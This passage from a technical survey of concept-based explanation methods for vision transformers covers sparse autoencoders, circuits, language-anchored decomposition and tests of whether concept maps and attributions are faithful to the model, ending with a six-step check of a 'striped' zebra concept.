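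The 2024 study of video transformers by Kowal, Dave and colleagues also uses factorisation, but with a different constraint. It groups the keys in each attention head into regions that can extend over several frames, then applies convex NMF. In the usual form of this method, every concept is a weighted average of actual feature vectors. Only the weights and concept strengths have to be non-negative, so the concepts can have negative entries.

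Removing one concept at a time barely affected the models, because transformers tolerate small changes in their attention layers. So to rank the concepts by importance, the researchers removed thousands of large random sets of concepts, each from all layers and heads at once. A concept's importance is the average loss of performance over the sets that included it.

The test used VideoMAE, a model that recognises actions. The baseline finds concepts from random crops and ranks those concepts by removing them one at a time.

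| Method | Most important removed first (lower is better) | Least important removed first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.240 | 0.300 |
| Baseline with the new ranking | 0.157 | 0.607 |
| New regions and new ranking | 0.094 | 0.625 |

The new ranking accounts for more than half of the improvement in the first column and nearly all of it in the second. Removing concepts one at a time can therefore make useful ones look unimportant in a transformer.

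Some concepts followed objects through a video. On DAVIS 2016, a video segmentation benchmark, concept maps from three models reached a mean IoU of 43–46%. Using points from these maps to prompt a separate segmentation model raised this to 67–68%, which suggests that coarse outlines accounted for much of the error. Finding the concepts needed no labels, but the researchers used labelled training videos to choose the ones that tracked objects best.

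### Curved regions of feature space

A concept can have a more complex shape in feature space than a line or a cluster around a centre. If the tokens for a rotating object formed a ring, for example, their average would fall in the empty middle. *Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines concepts as manifolds, regions of feature space that may be curved. It compresses the tokens with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together, and then uses HDBSCAN to find dense groups of any shape.

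They wanted to compare four ViT-Base models trained in different ways, not to explain individual predictions. They averaged tokens in 4 × 4 groups and kept one group per image, so each example covers 64 × 64 pixels. They left out the last transformer block of each model.

As a check, they assumed that a layer's concepts should match those of a neighbouring layer most closely. The table shows the proportion of layers for which this was true.

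| Method | Supervised | CLIP | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.45 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| MCD subspaces | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| k-means | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Curved regions | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

This is weak evidence for curved concepts in patch tokens. Of the 11 layers compared in each model, k-means trails by one layer in two models and ties in the other two. It trails by more for class tokens. Vielhaben and colleagues also report that HDBSCAN left a rather high share of tokens out of every cluster as noise, possibly because they could not sample enough tokens.

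In their comparison of the models, CLIP, DINO and MAE placed related concepts, such as different kinds of dog, near each other by layer 11, while the supervised ViT's concepts were less organised. Training on class labels may push similar classes apart so that the model doesn't confuse them. Concepts found in a supervised ViT may therefore be harder to group into broader categories.

### Sparse autoencoders

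The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mentioned earlier also describe a token through concept directions and strengths, but they can learn thousands of directions. The widely used TopK version has two steps:

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The first step turns token x into a list of feature strengths z and keeps only the k largest. The second step uses those features to rebuild the token as x̂. The columns of W_dec are the concept directions, and their entries can be positive or negative. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible.

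The SAEs in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reconstruct the residual stream with less than 15% of its variance unexplained. Sixteen people without experience in the field rated SAE features as easier to interpret than single neurons in every layer. Features in the middle layers were harder to understand than those in early or late layers. Some represented abstract patterns, such as the narrow gap between two objects.

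The paper then links features from different layers into a circuit, a small network meant to account for one prediction. The estimated importance of a link from feature u to a later feature d is

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) (∂d/∂u) (u − u′)

where m is the class score relative to the average over all classes, and u′ is the median value of u. Starting from the last layer, the method keeps the features that matter most to the class score, then the earlier features that affect them most, and so on back through the network. It also modifies the gradients to reduce noise. For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, it found features for green in the early layers and round shapes from layer 6. A feature for Granny Smith apples themselves followed in layer 9.

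To test a circuit C, the researchers set all other features to their median values:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

G is the full model and ∅ is a circuit with no features, so a score of 100% means the circuit fully recovers the class score. The table gives averages over circuits of different sizes for 1,500 ImageNet photographs.

| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
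| Random SAE features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Selected SAE features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

The selected features clearly account for much of each prediction, but the evidence for the links between them is weaker. In the supervised ViT, disabling the circuit's features in one layer reduced the activation of its later features by 54.5% on average, compared with 35.6% for random circuits. Each circuit can also include error terms, which contain whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

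The best evidence that the model uses these features came from disabling some of them. The ViT relied partly on graffiti to recognise freight cars, and the circuit contained a graffiti feature. For seven classes with misleading cues of this kind, the researchers disabled one cue feature per class. The model became better at telling images of the real object from images that showed only the cue, with AUC rising from 0.854 to 0.904. Overall accuracy barely changed, falling from 0.849 to 0.848.

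These circuits don't show where a feature occurs, because the method averages each feature over all tokens. The averaging made the method about 200 times faster. Plotting a single feature's strength for each patch still shows where it occurs, but not how features at different positions are linked.

The choice of tokens also affects what an SAE finds. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on register tokens and outlier patch tokens from DINOv2. Register features more often represented high-level concepts, while outlier features more often represented textures and backgrounds. Disrupting the most active register features lowered the cosine similarity to the original representation by 48.17%, compared with 0.31% for outlier features. This difference is surprising because Darcet and colleagues found global information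 in outliers, but registers may take over that role. An SAE trained only on patch tokens could miss the high-level concepts in registers.

### Do named parts stay in place?

Most discovery methods leave people to name the concepts. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, from July 2026, introduces language-anchored decomposition (LAD), which starts from the names. A language model proposes 25 visual concepts for each class, such as "pointy ears". To locate them, LAD draws a small red circle at each grid position in turn and uses CLIP to score how well the marked image matches each name. These scores form the strength table U, and LAD learns only the directions D that best rebuild the classifier's features. For a new image, it keeps D fixed and calculates new strengths, which give the concept maps.

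The paper tests LAD on 500 ImageNet classes with three measures, all of which should be high for a CNN:

- Agreement is the share of predictions that stay the same after reconstruction.
- Insertion measures how well the most important concepts restore the prediction.
- Deletion measures how much removing them damages it.

| Network and method | Agreement | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
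| ResNet-34, LAD | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| ResNet-34, CRAFT | 0.976 | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ResNet-34, ICE | 0.997 | 0.907 | 0.545 |
| ViT-B/16, LAD | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

In the ViT, LAD rebuilt the patch tokens that enter the last block. Removing concepts had almost no effect, and the maps were diffuse. "Large ears" covered an elephant's whole head and outline, "cold blooded" highlighted the rocks and water around a crocodile, and "playful cubs" covered an entire picture of a bear. Concepts defined by colour or texture, such as "yellow peel" on a banana, did better.

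According to the paper, removing concepts from the patch tokens has little effect because the prediction comes from the class token, which LAD leaves unchanged. The paper therefore warns against comparing deletion scores with those of CNNs. It attributes the diffuse maps to the geometry of patch tokens and to token mixing. It concludes that reconstruction carries over to ViTs but localisation does not.

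The first half of that conclusion is doubtful, because the unchanged class token could also explain the high agreement and insertion scores. By the last block, the class token already carries much of the information needed for the prediction, so the prediction might survive even if LAD rebuilt the patch tokens badly. There is reason to think it did, because LAD keeps both U and D non-negative, so its reconstruction has no negative entries. If the values in the patch tokens are spread evenly around zero, the reconstruction loses at least half of their squared length. A fairer test would replace the class token with a fixed value before the last block, as Ghiasi and colleagues did, so that the prediction had to come from the patch tokens.

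LAD failed to localise concepts in the ViT, but this doesn't show that ViT patch tokens can't locate them. Net2Vec found whole objects about as well in ViT-B/16 as in a CNN, although it learned from masks and those objects were larger than most parts. The constraint on negative values may also have harmed LAD's maps, and "cold blooded" is a poor test because it has no visible location. LAD had trouble with a CNN too. On photographs of skin lesions, its concepts mostly highlighted the lesion's edge and the surrounding skin instead of the interior, where much of the diagnostic detail is.

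The paper also claims, wrongly, that no earlier discovery method was designed for both CNNs and ViTs. *Visual Concept Connectome* covered both in 2024, including an ordinary ViT with localised segments. In 2023, MCD covered ResNet-50 and Swin, and its paper described the method as applicable beyond CNNs. The claim is fair for the original versions of ICE and CRAFT, since both require non-negative features, but LAD has the same constraint.

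## How can one test whether these explanations are faithful to the model?

A linear classifier can find a concept in a layer even if the prediction doesn't depend on it. In the earlier example with one dimension for stripes and one for ears, a classifier could find stripes, but the zebra score had the gradient (0, 1) and so depended only on ears.

With the concept vector (1, 0), TCAV would correctly give a sensitivity of zero. But if most of the "striped" photographs showed zebras, the vector would tilt towards ears. If it became (1, 1)/√2, the sensitivity would be 0.71 for every image, and the TCAV score would reach 1.0 even though the model ignores stripes.

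| Result | What it supports | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | The layer has information about the concept at roughly the right positions | That the prediction uses it, or that it came from those patches |
| High TCAV score | A tiny step along the vector raises the class score for most images | That the vector represents the named concept, or that the effect is large |
| Plausible heatmap | High values fall where a person expects them | That the highlighted patches contributed to the prediction |

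*The Explainability Illusion* shows that a plausible heatmap can reveal little about the model. For dozens of models, it scored each patch token for the image's class as if it were the class token, then compared the average scores inside and outside the object. The object scored higher in 98.4% of images for ViT-B/16 and 92.2% for DeiT-B/16, but in only 1.4% for DeiT-S/16, a smaller model that also classifies accurately, and 2.0% for CLIP-B/16. The paper also proves that a toy transformer can implement the same optimal rule whether its map scores the object above or below the background. Later blocks transform a token before its information reaches the class token, so a patch's score need not match its contribution.

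*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) reports that masking up to 70% of the image did not reduce a supervised ViT-B/16's accuracy when the masked patches were the highest-scoring ones. Those patches were mostly background, and their features correlated strongly with the class token. Masking the lowest-scoring patches reduced accuracy by up to 60%.

### Random vectors, orders and weights

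Kim and colleagues use a comparison with random image sets to check whether a TCAV score could have arisen by chance. The tilted vector above would pass this test easily, because it reflects a real difference between the image sets. A stricter test uses concept and control images that differ only in the concept.

Insertion and deletion scores also need a random baseline. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) tested heatmaps for a ViT-Base on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. Restoring patches in random order gave an insertion score of 0.951, and five of the ten existing methods did worse. Deletion separated the methods better. A random order again scored 0.951, compared with 0.779 for the best existing method and 0.691 for the paper's own method.

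Another control, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018, replaces trained weights with random ones. A heatmap that hardly changes can't depend much on what the model learned. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) applied this test to IsoPartFormer, their ViT classifier that adds up evidence from object parts. Randomising its class prototypes, and then also its fine-tuned blocks, reduced the rank correlation with the original explanations to zero.

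The result of a randomisation test on a concept map depends on which blocks the analyst randomises. A Net2Vec map from block 8 doesn't depend on blocks 9 to 12, so randomising those would ruin the prediction but leave the map unchanged. The map alone therefore can't show that the model uses the concept. Randomising blocks 1 to 8 and then training a new vector shows how much of the IoU depends on what the model learned. Some colours and textures may still be easy to find, since the residual connection carries the projected pixels forward.

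### Deleting patches without misleading the model

If a heatmap correctly locates the evidence for a prediction, deleting the highlighted patches should change that prediction. But the deletion can also affect the model in ways unrelated to the lost evidence. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this effect missingness bias. When they blacked out random patches of ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With a quarter of the image missing, the predictions had little connection to what remained.

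With a ViT, an analyst can drop tokens instead. After the model adds the position embeddings, the analyst deletes the unwanted tokens and passes the rest through the blocks. Blocking all attention to those tokens before the softmax has the same effect. In Jain and colleagues' tests, a ViT-S with dropped tokens kept its original prediction much longer than the ResNet, and any new prediction was usually related to the old one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives similar examples and recommends dropping tokens for this reason.

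Missingness bias can also hide the difference between good and bad explanations. Jain and colleagues ranked patches with LIME, then deleted the top-ranked ones. Deleting patches in random order changed the ResNet's predictions about as quickly as following its own LIME ranking, but the ViT's predictions clearly changed fastest when patches were deleted according to its own ranking.

These comparisons changed the architecture and the deletion method at the same time. In an appendix, a ViT-S with blacked-out patches also showed much less bias than the ResNet, though dropping tokens reduced the bias further. Grey or black patches are therefore less harmful in a ViT than the main results might suggest.

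Jain and colleagues conclude that ViTs need no retraining for such tests. Covert and colleagues, however, found that most deletion methods worked well only with less than 25% of patches missing. Above that level, the outputs of models without fine-tuning drifted, even when attention to the missing patches was blocked. The two teams used different datasets and measures. Jain and colleagues mainly tracked the predicted class, which can stay the same while the other probabilities change.

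Fine-tuning the model on partial images solved much of the mismatch between training and test images, but the results then apply to the fine-tuned model, not the original. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) also matches the training and test images, using single deletions so that one model can be used to compare many attribution methods.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found the bias in ViT-B/16 models for medical images when they blacked out patches. In one brain scan, the prediction changed from "tumour" to "healthy" although the tumour was still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after deletion:

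bias = KL( class frequencies after deletion ‖ class frequencies before )

KL divergence is zero when the two sets of frequencies match. If a model predicts "healthy" for 50% of complete scans and 90% of partly blacked-out ones, the bias is 0.37. But the measure can miss errors that cancel out. If blacking out parts of the scans changed as many predictions from "tumour" to "healthy" as from "healthy" to "tumour", the bias would be zero.

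Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias by changing the class scores z to Wz + b, with W and b trained to recover the original prediction from partly deleted images. This often worked better than retraining the model or blocking attention. However, it adjusts only the outputs, so it can't restore evidence that the network failed to use. With 1,000 classes, it also requires fitting about a million parameters, though a diagonal W would need far fewer.

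The replacement for deleted pixels can change which attribution method ranks best. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2025) found that the deletion rankings of more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50 depended heavily on the replacement, and found the same instability in a ViT. A linear model with the score x₁ + 3x₂ shows why. For the two-pixel image (6, 1), setting the first pixel to zero changes the score by 6 and setting the second to zero changes it by 3, so the first looks more important. Adding 0.5 to the first pixel changes the score by 0.5 and adding 0.5 to the second changes it by 1.5, so the second looks more important.

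Insertion rankings were more stable, but 80% of the insertion score accumulated while the images were still unlike the training data. Picard and colleagues also replaced whole images, and for most replacements, the model still confidently predicted a class. Running a fully replaced image through the model is an easy way to check for this before any deletion test.

### Does the evidence come from the highlighted patch?

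Deleting a patch can also show whether the concept score at that position comes from the patch itself. Tomczyk and colleagues test this by computing a region's evidence e under three conditions: with the full image, with only that region visible, and with only that region removed. Summing over all regions gives two measures:

cross-part conflation = Σ |e(region alone) − e(full image)| / Σ |e(full image)|

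retained evidence = Σ |e(region removed)| / Σ |e(full image)|

For example, if a wheel scores 10 in the full image, 6 on its own and 7 after its pixels have been removed, the conflation is 40% and the retained evidence is 70%.

They applied these measures to classifiers that explain a prediction through object parts or groups of patches. The table gives results on bird photographs, using the average colour as the replacement. "Isolated" means that the model encodes each region without any other patch tokens, and "retrained" means that its last blocks and classifier have adapted to this isolated encoding.

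| Model | Conflation | Retained evidence | Accuracy, original | Isolated | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 49.0% | 83.7% | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoViT | 9.8% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 42.8% | 66.0% | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| SOP | 1.7% | 11.6% | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% |

ProtoPNet and ProtoViT clearly depend on information from outside the regions they highlight. The evidence is less clear for PDiscoFormer, because retraining recovered almost all of its lost accuracy. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from unfamiliar inputs rather than a need for patches outside the regions it highlights.

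Retained evidence should also be compared with a baseline. If a real wheel scores 8 and a blank patch scores 5, 62.5% of the evidence remains even without leakage from elsewhere. IsoPartFormer encodes its parts separately, which rules out leakage, yet it still retained 5.9% of the evidence with the average colour and 18.8% with blurring.

This study didn't include TCAV or Net2Vec, but an analyst can apply both measures to a concept map by using a patch's presence score as e. Tomczyk and colleagues also replaced a part with the same part from a photograph of another class, which avoids blank regions. To test a concept map, an analyst could similarly replace a striped patch with a plain one and check whether its "striped" score falls.

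### Removing a concept from every token

To test whether the prediction uses a concept, an analyst can remove the concept vector's direction from the tokens and run the remaining blocks. With a vector v of length 1, the edit is

zᵢ′ = zᵢ − (v · zᵢ) v for every token i

Every token then has a concept score of zero, but zero may not be a normal value. If tokens score about 10 without the concept and 15 with it, setting them to zero moves them much further from normal than they were before. A safer target is m, the average score in images without the concept:

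zᵢ′ = zᵢ − (v · zᵢ − m) v

For a small edit, the class score changes by approximately −Σᵢ (v · zᵢ − m)(v · ∇ᵢh). With m = 0, this is the negative of the sum of the contribution map described earlier. The removal test therefore checks this gradient-based estimate on an edit of realistic size instead of an infinitesimal one.

Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, object that deleting a concept may leave part of it behind, disturb other concepts, or push features outside their normal range, where the network behaves unpredictably. Using m corrects only the average along one direction, so a token with a zebra's outline but no stripes may still be unlike anything in the model's training data.

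Later layers may also recover the concept. The edit removes one direction from one layer, but the same information may remain in other directions. A later MLP could also rebuild "wheel" from features for rubber and round shapes. If the analyst edits only the patch tokens, the class token keeps its own copy of the concept information. Training a new concept classifier on the edited tokens and on later layers would show whether the concept remains. Repeating the edit in every later layer could prevent recovery, but each layer needs its own vector and every edit adds distortion.

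A small effect is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the concept, as Kowal and colleagues' experiments on video transformers showed.

A large effect from removing a concept's direction needs a control. Removing a random direction is too weak a control because, in a 768-dimensional space, this removes on average only 1/768 of a token's squared length, or 0.13%. A fairer control shifts each token by the same distance along another concept vector.

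### Can the explanation reproduce the output?

Kumar and Ahuja consider deletion tests unreliable. Their CVPR 2026 paper instead tests whether an explanation contains enough information to calculate the model's outputs. It covers methods that discover their own concepts, such as ICE and CRAFT. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), predicts the score of class i as a weighted sum:

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ sᵢₖ

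Here sᵢₖ is the strength of the class's concept k in the image, and αᵢₖ is the importance the explanation assigns to it. SURF reports the average error in the class scores and the probability error, which is half the total absolute difference between the real and predicted probabilities. If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the explanation gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the probability error is 0.2.

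ICE's own measure rebuilds the layer's features from the concepts, then passes them to the original classifier. ConceptSHAP, another discovery method, first passes the concepts through an extra network with a million trained parameters. Neither method's measure uses the importance values that the user sees or captures errors across all classes.

Kumar and Ahuja checked the measures with explanations of known quality for a ResNet-50. They started with a perfect explanation, a copy of the classifier's weights, and then randomised parts of it. The two middle columns show how often the predicted class matched the model's.

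| Explanation | ICE's measure | ConceptSHAP's measure | SURF probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 9.0% | 0.000 |
| Random importance values | 100% | 9.0% | 0.862 |
| Random concepts and importance values | 3.3% | 97.6% | 0.883 |

ICE's measure did not detect the random importance values, and ConceptSHAP's scored the fully random explanation far higher than the perfect one. SURF ranked all three correctly, but it had an advantage because its formula has the same form as the classifier whose weights make up the perfect explanation.

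Several established methods score poorly under SURF. With five concepts per class on the same ResNet-50, the probability error was 0.882 for ConceptSHAP, 0.878 for CRAFT and 0.628 for ICE. ConceptSHAP and CRAFT did about as badly as the fully random explanation. A sparse autoencoder did best, with an error of 0.195, followed by two versions of MCD at 0.384 and 0.426.

However, CRAFT identified the model's predicted class 90.6% of the time. Its scores may be on the wrong scale, which would make the probabilities too even, but scale can't be the only problem because the rank correlation across all classes was just 0.068. Another cause, Kumar and Ahuja point out, is that CRAFT and ICE learn concepts from images of one class at a time, whereas SURF also applies them to images of other classes. A poor SURF score therefore doesn't show that CRAFT's explanation of "dog" fails on photographs of dogs.

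There is little evidence on ViTs. Kumar and Ahuja tested two concept-discovery methods on one ViT, which estimates people's ages. The sparse autoencoder's explanations differed from the model's output by 3.67 years on average, and those of CDISCO, which uses singular value decomposition, by 32.6 years. They excluded ICE and CRAFT, which require non-negative features, because ViT features can be negative. SURF works only on the input to the final linear layer, which was one vector per image in these tests, so it can't evaluate concept maps from a ViT's middle blocks.

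Researchers still use reconstruction and deletion tests. In the ResNet-34 results from *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, the methods have nearly the same agreement scores. FACE, a method related to LAD, beats LAD on concept deletion (0.939) but not on insertion.

### Planted evidence and user studies

Benchmarks can avoid some of these problems by controlling what the model sees. *FunnyBirds* (2023) uses synthetic birds with removable parts. The change in a model's output when a bird's beak is removed, for example, estimates the beak's true importance. The paper scored 24 combinations of models and explanation methods this way. *VISION DIFFMASK* (2023) designed a faithfulness task for masks over ViT patches and reports that its own masks were faithful, while other methods were not consistently faithful. The task and the method come from the same paper, so independent tests would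 be more convincing.

Planted shortcuts are another way to test faithfulness. Rahman and colleagues' skin classifiers and the timestamps that Pahde and colleagues printed on photographs have already provided known targets for ViTs. The timestamps could also test localisation, because if a network relies on them, a contribution map traced back to the pixels should highlight the printed digits.

User studies show whether an explanation helps people, not whether it is faithful. In a pilot by Tomczyk and colleagues, 33 participants predicted the model's decision 51.5% of the time with IsoPartFormer's explanations, compared with 46.5% for ProtoViT, 38.4% for Grad-CAM and 33.3% for PDiscoFormer. Tomczyk and colleagues report a significant difference only between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer. The classifiers differed as well as the explanations, so the study is weak evidence that faithfulness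 itself helped participants.

Confidence can also mislead. With PDiscoFormer's explanations, participants were slightly more confident when they were wrong (2.54) than when they were right (2.40).

### Checking one claim about one ViT

Suppose the claim is that a ViT-B/16 uses "striped" to recognise zebras. A reasonable check has six steps:

1. Choose the layer, tokens and test images before looking at any results. For patch tokens, use a layer before the last block.
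2. Train the concept vector and measure its IoU on new photographs, including striped objects against unusual backgrounds. Compare it with vectors trained on shuffled masks and on a network with random weights.
3. Recalculate the concept score of the highlighted patches with all other patches dropped, then with only those patches removed. Use a blank image as the baseline.
4. Measure the sign and size of the zebra score's sensitivity to the vector. Compare it with vectors from random images and from photographs of horses without stripes.
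5. Shift every token, including the class token, to the average "striped" score of images without stripes. Compare the effect with equally large shifts along other concept vectors, and check whether later layers recover the concept.
6. Replace the stripes in zebra photographs with a plain coat, and separately drop the striped patches. Drop less than a quarter of all patches, and compare the effect with dropping the same number of other patches from the animal.

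If changing the photograph and changing the tokens each lower the zebra score clearly more than the controls do, the model probably uses stripes. If only changing the photograph does, the vector may be incomplete or later layers may have rebuilt the concept. If only changing the tokens does, the edit may have damaged something else.
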